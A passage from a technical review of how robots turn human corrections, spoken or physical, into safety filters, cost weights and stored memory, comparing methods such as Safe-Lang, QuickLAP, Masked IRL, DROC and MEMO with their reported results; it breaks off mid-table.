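Only Safe-Lang respected both the physical obstacles and the spoken rule. With it, the physical robot took 26.2 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 17.6 seconds for the version that cut through the tape. The filter was in control for 24 per cent of the home-gym run and 62 per cent of the hallway run.

Plan-Lang treated the same regions as costs, giving its planner a high penalty for entering them. In the hallway, it slowed down at the rug but still crossed it. The planner also ignored disturbances and had trouble finding a way through narrow gaps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using costs instead of constraints. The results are also limited to one yes-or-no outcome for each version in each scene, with no success rate over repeated runs.

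### How wording changes the region

The same rule can produce very different regions depending on how the user phrases it. Santos and colleagues tried four phrases in each scene and compared the inferred region with the true one in two ways:

- area ratio = inferred area ÷ true area;
- overlap = area that the two regions share ÷ total area that they cover together.

The ratio shows whether the region is about the right size, and the overlap shows whether it is also in the right place. A region of exactly the right size in the wrong corner of the room has a ratio of 1 and an overlap of 0.

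In the home gym, "floormat and weights" gave an area ratio of 0.83, while "exercise station" gave 4.04 because OWLv2 drew its box around most of the room. In the hallway, the ratio stayed fairly close to 1 whether the user said "carpet", "rug", "expensive rug" or "rug in the hallway". The rug's visible edge probably helps, whereas people could disagree about where an exercise station ends.

The overlap was fairly low in both scenes. Santos and colleagues attribute this to the distance limit, which leaves out the far parts of a region. They found that it made little difference to the driving, which depends mostly on the floor nearby.

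A ratio of 0.83 means that at least 17 per cent of the area the user cared about is missing from the failure set. The robot can drive over that part without its filter detecting a violation. Only the user can discover the error, perhaps from a wheel mark on the mat. A ratio of 4.04 means that at least three quarters of the forbidden area is floor the user never meant to forbid. This error is easier to notice because the robot takes long detours or stops moving.

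Later tests suggest that the same method can make some forbidden regions too large and others too small. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) combined Safe-Lang's method for inferring regions with a different safety filter and tested it on a simulated robot, using four commands such as "avoid the swimming pool" with five runs each. The robot respected the command in only 70 per cent of runs. In 45 per cent, it ran out of time because the inferred region blocked its route.

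### More precise regions and other kinds of rule

Feng and colleagues replaced the boxes with outlines. Their system combines two image models: one recognizes objects from a description but draws rough edges, and the other draws accurate edges but cannot identify the object the user is referring to. With this method, the robot followed all the "avoid" commands, but an oversized region stopped it in 5 per cent of runs.

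They also widened the range of rules so that the failure set can include more than places. The language model GPT-4o turns each command into five entries: the type of rule, the object, a distance to keep, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. For "be extra careful near stairs", the system calculates one margin for the distance to the stairs and another for the speed, then takes the larger of the two, so the robot violates the rule only if it is both too close and too fast.

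GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other 8. The success rate for the whole task, which meant reaching the goal without breaking any rule, was 90 per cent for commands like "move slowly near the sofa" and 60 per cent for vaguer ones such as "fruits can fall from the trees".

At each step, their filter simulates 50 possible sequences of actions instead of calculating V for every state in advance. It improves on the best of them and keeps the one whose worst moment has the largest margin. One version takes about 2 milliseconds per decision and another about 10, so a new region can take effect as soon as the cameras have located it, without a 3-second update. However, the filter simulates only a short way ahead and may miss a safe path, so it has no formal guarantee. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little for a wheeled robot,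 which can brake to a stop within a few steps.

In a cluttered office, a user told a physical robot, "Don't go under the standing desk". A version with no language input took the shorter route under the desk. Safe-Lang marked such a large region as forbidden that the robot ran out of time, while the new system went around the desk and reached the goal. These results are good, but they provide little evidence about corrections in the middle of a motion, because the user gave every command at the start of the run. The simulation also assumed perfect sensors.

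### What the guarantee covers

Santos and colleagues credit their robot's success to "strong safety guarantees". The mathematical guarantee is that a robot starting where V is positive will never enter the failure set. For the person who gave the correction, the guarantee holds only if several other conditions are met.

The inferred region has to match the area the person meant. With an area ratio of 0.83, the filter can work perfectly and still let the robot onto the mat. The calculation also has to finish in time, and it did not when the command came at 12 seconds.

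The model of the robot's motion must also be accurate. The model used here assumes that the robot sets its speed directly, so it can stop instantly. A heavier robot that needed 0.25 m to stop, as in the earlier example, would slide over the tape from a position the filter had classed as safe. Switching early would compensate for some of that error if the extra margin were large enough.

The detector is probably the weakest part, because the calculation assumes its output is correct. If OWLv2 misses the tape, V is positive on the far side of it and the filter does not intervene. Newer models do not remove this problem. Tabbara and colleagues gave eleven vision-language models 500 images of a simulated robot arm, each with a rule about objects to avoid. Half the images showed a violation, such as a bottle the arm had knocked over. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 56.4 per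 cent of the violations, and four models recognized fewer than 2 per cent because they classed almost every image as safe. Recognizing a violation is a different task from finding caution tape, but both require the model to connect a rule to what the camera shows.

Santos and colleagues suggest calibrating the model's output by measuring its errors and widening the region to allow for them. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with images instead of words. The user shows the robot an image of a situation to avoid, and the system counts any sufficiently similar situation as a violation. It sets the similarity threshold using pairs of situations that a person would call the same failure. For example, if there were 99 such pairs and the user accepted missing 5 per cent of failures, the system would rank the pairs from most to least similar and set the threshold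 at the similarity of the 95th pair.

This lets the user control how cautious the robot is without retraining it. But the calibration covers only the similarity measure. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to V, assuming that the errors in their learned V are small.

### Over the laptop, with coffee

A wheeled robot is always on the floor, so an outline on the floor is enough for "avoid the rug", but an outline is not enough for the arm that carries coffee across a desk. If the arm had to keep out of all the space above the laptop's outline, it could not carry a dry sponge over the laptop or reach down to close the lid. If the outline applied only at desk height, the arm could still carry coffee over the laptop.

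To represent the correction, the failure set must therefore depend on height and on what the gripper is holding. One way is to define a separate g for each held object. Everywhere above the laptop, g is then zero or negative when the gripper holds coffee, but positive when it holds a sponge, as long as the arm does not touch anything.

Brunke and colleagues' system, in which a language model proposes the limits, works this way. It fits separate rounded shapes to the laptop's keyboard and screen. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability would be hard to use here because its grid grows very quickly with the number of variables. For a ten-variable quadcopter model, Herbert and colleagues needed 2.8 hours with a warm start and 3.7 hours without one, even after splitting the problem into smaller parts.

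Brunke and colleagues instead use control barrier functions, which do not require V. A function h is positive where the arm may be and zero at the boundary, and the filter limits how fast h may fall. In one demonstration the limit was h² per second normally and a quarter of that when caution was needed. At h = 0.4 (an illustrative value), h could fall by at most 0.16 per second normally and 0.04 with caution. Because the limit shrinks with h, the arm slows down as it nears the boundary. The filter recalculates 45 times a second and picks the allowed joint speeds closest to those the operator or policy requested. Like the wheeled robot's filter, it assumes that the motors reach the chosen speed at once.

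In a scene with a laptop and books, a person steered the arm while it held a cup of water. With a filter that only prevented collisions, the arm broke the limits 42 per cent of the time. With the full system, it never broke them in any of 40 test motions. The test counted only violations of limits that the system itself had imposed. In a separate test, GPT-4o found 99 per cent of the limits the researchers considered correct, but only 60 per cent of the limits it proposed were correct. The researchers had adjusted the prompt until it did well on that test, so it may do worse elsewhere. The limit on tilting the cup is also weaker than the others, because the calculation treats it as a penalty.

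Tabbara and colleagues instead start from the user's words. They train a single neural network to estimate V from camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle". The network learns to produce a different V for each rule, so a new sentence needs no new calculation. It also counts an object in the gripper as part of the arm when estimating distances. In simulation, the network reduced collisions, but far from reliably.

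| Simulated task | No filter | Filter with exact object positions | Filter with camera images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving a block: runs with a forbidden collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: runs completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: runs with a forbidden collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |

When the arm headed straight for a forbidden object in the block task, it hit the object in 26 per cent of runs if the network had trained on that object and in 52 per cent if it had not. Tabbara and colleagues say that their filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey a rule. The filter also handles only the types of rule it has trained on, which do not include "not over the laptop while you're carrying coffee".

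A filter for this rule also has to intervene safely. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that stopping is not always safe, because abrupt braking may spill a hot drink. An arm that halts at the edge of the laptop may obey the correction and still spill coffee on the keyboard. To prevent this, the filter would have to count hard braking with a full cup as a violation too, which makes the unsafe zone larger. If, for illustration, the arm could brake at no more than 0.1 m/s² without spilling, it would need 1.25 metres to stop from 0.5 m/s, which is more than many desks have room for. From 0.1 m/s it would need only 5 centimetres, so the arm would have to carry the coffee slowly from the start.

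## Turning a correction into a cost

A forbidden region keeps the arm away from the laptop, however long the detour. But a person who says "not so close to the laptop" would probably accept a close pass on a crowded desk, so a cost suits the remark better. Much of the research on learning from corrections uses costs for every remark, even those that sound like prohibitions.

### The price of crossing the laptop

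The usual starting point is a linear model:

reward = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

The robot sums each feature over the whole motion and picks the motion with the highest total. A cost is the same sum with the sign reversed, so the robot picks the motion with the lowest cost.

Suppose the arm's cost is the length of its path in metres plus w for every metre it travels above the laptop. The straight path is 0.80 m long, with 0.30 m of it above the laptop, so it has a cost of 0.80 + 0.30w. The detour around the laptop is 1.10 m long, so it has the lower cost when w exceeds 1.

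| | w = 0.5 | w = 2 | w = 2, clutter on the desk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the straight path | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Cost of the detour | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| What the arm does | Crosses the laptop | Takes the detour | Crosses the laptop |

The weight sets the trade-off between metres of detour and metres above the laptop. At w = 2 the arm accepts a detour of up to 1.40 m, and at w = 3 up to 1.70 m. Every finite weight has such a limit, which distinguishes a cost from a constraint. If clutter blocks every way around the laptop, the arm crosses above it at any finite weight.

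A very large weight behaves almost like a constraint, but it distorts the other trade-offs. At w = 1,000, the crossing adds about 300 to the cost. If knocking over a vase adds 50, the arm would knock over the vase to avoid the laptop.

### Inferring the weights from what people do

Nobody tells a robot that w is 2. The robot has to infer the weights from people's behaviour, and for that it needs a model of how people choose. The standard one treats a person as noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick good motions and sometimes pick worse ones:

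P(motion | weights) ∝ exp(β × reward of the motion).

β measures how reliably the person picks the better motion. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick any motion, and at a very high β they always pick the best one. Many methods fix β at 1 and leave it out.

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the weights after a correction. Suppose that w is either 0 or 2, that both are equally likely before the correction, and that β is 10. The person pushes the arm onto the detour. Someone with w = 2 would choose the detour over the straight path 95 per cent of the time, and someone with w = 0 only 5 per cent. After one push, the robot should therefore assign a 95 per cent probability to w = 2.

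With many features and continuous weights, this calculation takes too long to do while the arm is moving. Methods that learn from pushes, including the 2017 arm of Bajcsy and colleagues, use a shortcut. They compare the features of the person's motion with those of the robot's planned motion and call the difference ΔΦ. The logarithm of the probability then has two parts that depend on the weights. One is weights × ΔΦ, which rewards weights that favour the person's motion. The other is a penalty for moving away from the old weights, (new − old)² / 2s, where s says how freely the weights may change. The total is highest at

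new weights = old weights + s × ΔΦ.

In the desk example, the push adds 0.30 m of path and removes 0.30 m above the laptop. If s is 1 and the arm starts with no concern for the laptop, it needs two pushes (illustrative figures again):

| | Weight on path length | Weight on metres above the laptop | Straight path | Detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
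| After one push | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| After two pushes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The arm now goes around the laptop, but the update also cut the weight on path length by more than half, although the person never said that long paths were fine. That change will affect every later task, even those without a laptop.

The new laptop weight is also only just high enough to make the arm take the detour. Once it does, the person has no reason to push again, so learning stops. The laptop weight is now 1.5 times the length weight, and the arm will cross again whenever the detour exceeds 1.25 m. Corrections like this teach a robot to handle the trade-offs that someone watched, but give it little information about harder ones.

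The shortcut only requires the person's motion to be better than the robot's plan, not perfect. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) supports reading corrections this way. In 876 corrections from 120 people, comparing the corrected motion with the one it replaced was particularly effective for inferring the person's goal.

### A sentence as a map of costs

A spoken correction provides no corrected motion to compare with the original, so in 2022 Sharma and colleagues trained a neural network to produce the cost directly. The network takes an overhead image of the table, the arm's position and the sentence. It outputs a map that assigns a cost to every position, a similar map for speed, and a mask that marks where the costs apply. The planner multiplies the maps by the mask and adds the result to its existing cost. The mask limits the costs to a path to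 the goal for "go to the left of the bottle", but applies them to the whole table for "stay away from the bottle".

In the training maps for "stay away", the cost is highest at the object's centre and falls steadily with distance, with no edge where a forbidden area begins. The maps also share one scale, from 0 to 255, so the network probably makes "stay away" about equally strong for a sponge and for a laptop.

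The planner got stuck on 6.4 per cent of the simulated problems. One sentence got it unstuck in 81 per cent of those cases, and a second sentence raised that to 93 per cent. When the sentence alone had to direct the arm, the system succeeded with 95 per cent of "stay away" instructions but only 45 per cent of "left of" and 20 per cent of "behind". Success generally meant ending within 20 pixels of the goal, so the 95 per cent may be a poor measure of how much room the arm gave the object on the way.

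The network was trained on only four objects, including a mustard bottle and a can of spam. On a physical arm, it handled 17 of 20 new phrasings but only 4 of 10 new objects. It worked for cups, a plate, a fork and a ketchup bottle, and failed on a book, a banana and a pen. Current vision-language models recognize far more objects. The flat map is a more lasting problem, because a view from above cannot distinguish "over the laptop" from "resting on the laptop". *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey, also notes that two-dimensional cost maps work poorly in three-dimensional scenes.

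### Joining words to a push

QuickLAP returns to named features and uses words and a push together. Abi Nader and colleagues send each correction to GPT-4o twice. Both times the model also sees what the push changed. In the first call it returns a mask, which is 1 for each feature the words concern and 0 for the rest. In the second it returns a proposed shift μ for each weight and a confidence m between 0 and 1. The system then updates every weight separately:

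new weight = old weight + (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (σ² / v + 1).

Here v depends on the mask. It is about 1 for a feature the words concern and about one millionth for any other, so the other weights hardly move. σ² measures how vague the words were and equals k² × (1 − m)² / (m + 0.001)², where k is a constant. If the language model is fully confident, σ² is zero and the weight moves by exactly μ. If it has no confidence, σ² is very large and the formula reduces to v × ΔΦ, which is the update from a push alone.

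On the desk, let k be 1 and let the language model propose raising the laptop weight from 0 by 1.5. One push with one sentence then gives these illustrative results:

| Confidence in the words | σ² | New laptop weight | What the arm does next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 ("not over the laptop") | 0.06 | 1.43 | Takes the detour |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.90 | Crosses the laptop |
| 0.2 ("careful!") | 16 | 0.37 | Crosses the laptop |

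The weight on path length stays at 1 in all three rows, which fixes the side effect of learning from pushes alone. But the mask does not speed up learning. With the mask but without μ, the laptop weight would rise by 0.30 per push, and the arm would need four pushes instead of two.

To keep the weights stable, QuickLAP as published limits μ to five times the change that the push made to that feature. If nobody touches the arm, that change is zero, so μ is also zero, and the robot learns nothing from a person who only calls out "not over the laptop." Abi Nader and colleagues leave corrections by voice alone to future work.

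The first test used a simulated driver who wanted a car to keep away from traffic cones. The error in the table compares the learned weights with the true ones after four corrections. It measures only whether the robot has learned the relative importance of the features, not the overall size of the weights.

| Driving scene | Push only | Push and mask | QuickLAP | Reduction against push only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
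| One cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Several of each, four lanes | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

The paper's main claim, a reduction of over 70 per cent, holds for the two simple scenes but not for the two with other cars. In a simulated arm task, the error fell by 56 per cent, from 0.102 to 0.044.

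Even vague words reduced the error. Averaged over the scenes, it was 0.51 with pushes alone, 0.28 when the person also said "Be careful" and 0.17 when they said "Steer clear of the cone" instead. "Be careful" names no object, so most of its benefit must come from the information the language model receives about what the push changed. The error rose considerably when the researchers withheld that information.

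In simulation, a version that left the push out of the formula but still showed its effect to the language model did about as well as the full QuickLAP method. But when fifteen non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and a microphone, the full method had a significantly lower error than either words or pushes alone. People said things like "move to the right lane", which corresponds to no feature on the list, and one said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. Participants found QuickLAP more understandable and collaborative than the push-only version, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. They were copying a driving style the researchers had shown them, so the study didn't test how well the method learns people's own preferences.

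Each correction took roughly 3 to 6 seconds to process, including recording and transcription, so if the robot were already carrying a cup over a laptop, the new weight would help only on the next trip.

### Using words to settle what a demonstration was about

QuickLAP needs someone to list the features in advance, but *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) starts from raw measurements. In its task, a robot arm hands over a mug, and 19 numbers describe each moment: the gripper's position and orientation, the positions of a laptop and a person, and the height of the table. A neural network computes a reward from these numbers and an instruction.

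This network can represent more preferences than a short list of features can, but it can also go wrong in more ways. It is trained on demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole motion. A path that curves round the laptop could mean "avoid the laptop", "stay near the person" or "move in curves", and with few demonstrations the network may learn the wrong one.

Language narrows the choice. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers matter. For "stay away from the laptop", those are the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Training then minimizes

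demonstration loss + λ × masking loss.

The demonstration loss is low when the demonstrated motions are likely under the noisily rational model. To calculate the masking loss, the program adds random noise to each unmarked number in turn and measures how much the reward changes. For example, if the instruction is about the laptop and moving the person changes the reward, the masking loss goes up. The constant λ sets the weight of the masking loss.

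A simpler method would set the unmarked numbers to zero, but then a single mistake by the language model removes information the network needs. With the masking loss, strong evidence from the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark. In simulation, the simpler method needed up to 33 per cent more demonstrations to perform as well. A network that received the instruction but no mask needed 4.7 times as many on average.

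If the instruction is just "stay away", GPT-5 first tries to complete it by explaining why the demonstration differs from the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path detours around the table, the likely answer is "stay away from the table". When several answers fit, the model returns all of them, and each becomes a training example.

In a test with six preferences, GPT-5's answers included the right instruction 76 per cent of the time. The masks also improved, but still contained many errors. When the instructions were vague, only 53 per cent of the numbers that the model marked as relevant were relevant. Clarification raised this to 71 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for instructions that were clear from the start.

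Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a physical arm, covering 50 preferences. Hwang and colleagues had each method choose the best motion from a test set. The gap between the chosen motions and the true best was 45 per cent smaller for Masked IRL than for the network without masks.

A correction could supply the same kind of comparison, because the robot already has the path it was about to take and the person shows a different one. That should be enough for a language model to fill in what "stay away" leaves out. Learning the reward is harder, because the simulated tests used five to ten demonstrations for each preference, and someone who interrupts a robot gives one at most. Masked IRL therefore looks more useful for preparing a reward before the robot starts work than for changing it during a task.

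### Learning a limit instead of a price

All of these methods turn a correction into a penalty, so a robot may still violate the correction if obeying it would require a long enough detour. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead learn a constraint from corrections, without interpreting sentences. The user only indicates a direction, such as left or right, and the size of the correction doesn't matter.

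Their robot plans a short way ahead and minimizes its task cost, subject to the condition g ≤ 0, where

g = feature 0 + weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

This is almost the same sum as the linear reward, but here it determines whether the robot may carry out a motion. To make planning easier, the researchers replace the condition with a penalty, −γ × ln(−g), where γ is a small constant. The penalty rises without limit as g approaches zero, so crossing the boundary is always penalized more than a detour of any length, which no fixed w can achieve.

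The robot learns the weights by elimination:

1. It starts with a box containing all the weights it considers possible.
2. It acts on the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside what remains of the box.
3. When the user corrects it, it discards all weights under which the correction would have made things worse, and all weights under which its current plan was already unsafe.
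4. It returns to step 2 with the smaller set.

With r weights, each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume. Xie and colleagues use this to prove that the robot finds acceptable weights within

K = ln(volume of the target ÷ volume of the box) / ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up. The target is a small ball of weights that the user would accept. Suppose, for illustration, that each weight can range over 10 units and the ball has a radius of 0.5. The limit is then 7 corrections for two weights and 60 for five. In two simulation games, and with a physical arm that poured water while moving, people needed tens of corrections. That is few by the standards of machine learning, but a lot for someone who expects to say "not over the laptop" once.

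The proof makes three assumptions. The features must be able to express the user's limit, with the right weights somewhere in the starting box. The corrections must point, on average, in a direction that improves the combination of task cost and safety. The user must also correct the robot while its current plan is still on the safe side of the limit.

People who correct robots by voice would often break the last assumption, because many speak up only when the cup is already heading over the keyboard. By then the plan violates the limit they have in mind. Step 3 discards all weights under which the plan was unsafe, so a late correction can permanently eliminate the correct weights. Xie and colleagues leave such cases to an emergency stop.

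Their method can also detect and report when no weights in the starting box match what the user means, instead of returning the nearest wrong answer. Methods that learn costs usually give no such warning.

### When the robot lacks the feature the person means

A robot can only adjust the weights of features it already has. Suppose an arm carrying coffee has features for path length, height above the desk and distance from the person, but none for laptops. The user pulls the arm away from a laptop and towards themselves. Of the three features, distance from the person changes most, so the robot learns to carry coffee close to people. It will do this even when there is no laptop on the desk, and it may still pass over a laptop placed elsewhere.

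Speech does not automatically prevent this misattribution. QuickLAP prompts the language model to judge how relevant each listed feature is, but not whether a feature is missing. If the right feature is missing and the model marks none of the others as relevant, the formula leaves the weights almost unchanged and the correction is lost. If the model marks the closest match instead, the formula changes the wrong weight.

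Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed detecting the problem by estimating β, which measures how reliably people choose good motions, together with the weights. Other methods fix β. If a person's motion looks poor under every possible set of weights, either the person is acting almost at random or they care about something the robot cannot represent. In both cases the estimate of β is low, and the robot should not trust what it has just learned.

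A small example has four possible motions and two hypotheses about what the person wants. Under each hypothesis, one motion has cost 0 and the other three have cost 1.

| What the person chooses | Probability at β = 5 | Probability at β = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best motion under one hypothesis | 98% under that hypothesis | 25% |
| A motion that is poor under both | 0.7% under either | 25% |

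The first choice supports a high β and lets the robot identify the right hypothesis. The second is about 38 times as likely at β = 0 as at β = 5 under every hypothesis the robot considers. The robot raises an alarm when the most probable β is below a fixed threshold for every set of weights. Doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β, so β is comparable between hypotheses only if every set of weights has the same overall size.

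Bobu and colleagues illustrated this with an arm that moved cups to a table and had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table gave the correct weights and a high β. A less tidy demonstration by a real person gave the same weights with a somewhat lower β. The third demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

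How the robot should respond to an alarm depends on the task. It can stop and ask, which suits work that a person and a robot do together. It can also discard the correction, which protects the other weights but means that the person's objection has no effect. A system such as FLEX, in which a language model edits the list of features, could respond by adding a feature.

The test misses some errors. Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot may explain a correction fairly well with the features it has and mistake a missing feature for slight clumsiness in the person's push. This happens more often as the list of features grows, because a long list can explain almost any single push. Only further corrections in different situations would reveal the mistake. Their experiments used small sets of features.

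When two features explain a motion equally well, a high β also doesn't show that the robot has picked the right one. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) put a harmless cup next to a laptop and moved a robot arm away from both. None of the four models they tested could learn from such motions that only the laptop mattered. One model came close when the researchers kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop. They produced all the examples themselves and have not yet tried the method with users. A robot that has features for both objects and can match names to them would learn from the word "laptop" which one matters.

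## Keeping corrections in memory across tasks

A learned weight can hold only what the robot's features express, and a forbidden region belongs to one map. Several robot systems since 2023 have instead kept corrections as text, which can record anything a person says. Most of them follow the same cycle:

1. A language model rephrases the correction to remove details that mattered only at that moment.
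2. The system stores the result under a key, which describes the situation in which the person spoke.
3. Before a later task, the system compares the new situation with the stored keys and fetches the closest entries. This step is retrieval.
4. The system adds those entries to the prompt of the language model that plans the task or writes the robot's code.

"Not over the laptop" has to get through all four steps before it can change how the arm carries tomorrow's coffee.

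### Errors in the plan and errors in a skill

Much of this work starts from DROC, a system that Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023) presented in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*. DROC uses the language model GPT-4 to split a task into steps and write code for each one. In one example, a user asks the robot to put scissors in a closed drawer. The robot reaches for the scissors first, and the user says, "You should open the drawer first." The arm then misses the drawer handle, and the user says, "Move a little bit to the right."

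The first correction concerns the plan and the second a single skill, so they need different responses. GPT-4 classifies each correction, then writes either a new plan or new code for the current step. For a skill correction, it also determines how much of the earlier exchange is relevant. For example, it needs the previous correction to interpret "keep going" but not "move right a little bit".

When a step or plan is complete, GPT-4 extracts information from the exchange that could help later. From skill corrections it keeps numbers and descriptions, such as where to grip a handle and how far to pull it. From plan corrections it keeps sentences about the user, the robot, the task and the scene.

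DROC stores each item under the name of the task. For a new task, GPT-4 first picks the stored tasks with a similar meaning, and the system then compares images of the objects. The image comparison matters because "open the bottom drawer" resembles every entry about drawers, but a grip learned on a knob does not work on a horizontal handle. User preferences and facts about the robot are available for every task, so "Not over the laptop" would be easier to find if GPT-4 filed it as a preference rather than as a fact about fetching coffee.

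Zha and colleagues tested the plan corrections on seven pairs of tasks. A person corrected the robot on the first task of each pair, and the researchers counted how many corrections it needed on the second. They compared DROC with a version that only looked up old plans.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Corrections with DROC | Corrections with old plans only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User preferences | The user wants stationery in the white drawer | 0.5 | 1 |
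| What is feasible | The robot has one hand | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | Clothes of the same type go in the same place | 0 | 1.5 |
| The scene | The white shelf is full | 0.5 | 1.5 |

DROC at least halved the number of corrections, though each pair had only three trials. In the first round, it also needed fewer than half as many skill corrections as Code as Policies, an earlier method that treats each correction as a new instruction. Three of the researchers gave those skill corrections, so they knew what kind of sentence the system could use.

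An average of 0.5 still means about one repeated correction for every two tasks. That is a small nuisance when the preference concerns a drawer, but when the user has prohibited an action, each repeat means the robot had already begun to do it.

### Keys for actions and objects

DROC reuses one user's corrections from similar tasks. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents MEMO, a system designed to combine corrections from many people into skills for tasks that nobody had corrected. MEMO keeps a "skillbook" of advice and code.

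A person can stop the robot at any time and say what is wrong. A language model then rephrases the remark. For example, an instruction to place the gripper at position (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) to grab the handle becomes "move to the door handle". The memory key has two parts, the action the robot was attempting and the objects it was handling, such as "open" and "toaster door". A second model converts each part into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings.

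When the robot plans a new step, MEMO scores every stored entry against it:

score = (λ₁ × action similarity + λ₂ × object similarity) / (λ₁ + λ₂).

Each similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. A higher λ₁ favours entries about similar actions, so a search for a step that involves grasping will return advice filed under "grab" or "hold".

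Some advice should apply regardless of the action. If a user says "you hit the table while you were moving", the language model may also extract a general rule about keeping a safe height above the table. MEMO stores such rules under one shared key so that they can apply to any task.

The skillbook also holds code. After a successful step, the language model turns the code it used into a template by removing fixed values. Code that opened one toaster can become a function that opens any door, given the handle's position and the door's size. The robot uses a retrieved template as a reference when it writes new code, rather than running the template directly.

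The skillbook accumulates near-duplicates as it grows. Between tasks, MEMO clusters the entries that share a key and has the language model condense each cluster, using working code for the same action as a guide. This reduces fifty remarks about opening doors to a few and removes remarks that conflict with the working code.

To fill the skillbook, 20 people watched a simulated robot attempt 20 tasks and gave 224 pieces of feedback in their own words, including 37 on "Season the food". Christie and colleagues then tested MEMO and other methods on five held-out tasks for which they had no feedback, including pouring from a can and emptying a cabinet. MEMO succeeded in 78 per cent of simulated attempts, compared with 42 per cent for the next-best method.

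DROC-V, a version of DROC that received the same feedback, reached 40 per cent according to the results figure. The paper's text gives 28 per cent for DROC-V and 40 per cent for a robot without memory, but these two numbers are probably swapped, because a robot with an empty skillbook started at about 30 per cent.

MEMO did better partly because it removed entries that retrieval should not have returned. On the can-pouring task, the version without clustering kept retrieving irrelevant advice and succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the full system.

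The researchers then used the same skillbook on a physical arm, with five attempts at each of the five tasks.

| | MEMO | MEMO without clustering | DROC-V | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 88% | 84% | 60% | 12% |
| Successful attempts out of 25 | 22 | 21 | 15 | 3 |
| New corrections per attempt | 1.52 | 2.20 | 2.76 | None reported |

MEMO and the version without clustering differ by only one attempt here, so the success rates are weak evidence of whether clustering helps on a real robot. The drop in corrections is better evidence. These results are not zero-shot, because a person could correct the arm up to five times per attempt. The VLA π0.5 had trained on demonstrations of all 25 tasks, but the paper lists no corrections for it, so its 12 per cent does little to show what memory contributes.

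### Loading every stored rule

A system can avoid retrieval errors by loading its whole memory every time, as ARCHITECT does in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes a program for the robot, and a person corrects the result. The model turns each correction into a "skill", a short text with a rule or a piece of example code. The model receives every stored skill before it writes another program.

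Six participants each taught the robot to place a cup upright on a table and then to place a pasta box upright on a shelf. When the robot had the skills from a participant's own earlier session, the average number of corrections per trial fell from 4.67 to 0.83, and three participants gave none. In a separate test of the second task without live corrections, the robot failed for all six participants when the library was empty and succeeded for four when the library held the skills from the first task.

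The tasks were similar, since both required a firm grip, enough height and a gentle landing. What the robot learned also depended on what had gone wrong during the first task. The robot succeeded on the second task for all three participants who had given at least two corrections on the first, but for only one of the three who had given one. Chen and colleagues explain that the arm's grip was unreliable. If it happened to work on the first task, nobody corrected it, so the library contained no correction to help when the grip failed later.

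Loading the whole library becomes harder as it grows. Christie and colleagues chose retrieval because language models tend to perform worse on longer inputs. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test of household robots, provides a rough comparison. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol passed 67.0 per cent of the test episodes when it received the full text of all earlier scenes, and 77.4 per cent when it could search a memory of extracted facts instead. In one of the three households, though, the full text worked slightly better, at 78.7 per cent against 75.3.

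A household's standing prohibitions would take up far less space than a week of conversation, so it may be practical to load them all and retrieve only the tips. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which adds memory and safety checks to a VLA, does something close to this. It stores standing prohibitions under "profile:avoid" and puts every user's profile into every planning prompt. The language model must store only lasting rules, not wishes such as "no salt this time".

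### Why a missed prohibition costs more than a missed tip

Suppose the user said "not over the laptop" while the arm was carrying a cup, and a system like MEMO stored the correction under "carry" and "cup". The next day, the arm carries a dripping plant pot across the same desk. The action is the same, but a plant pot is not much like a cup. With equal weights and illustrative similarity values, the scores could be as follows.

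| Stored entry | Key | Action similarity | Object similarity | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
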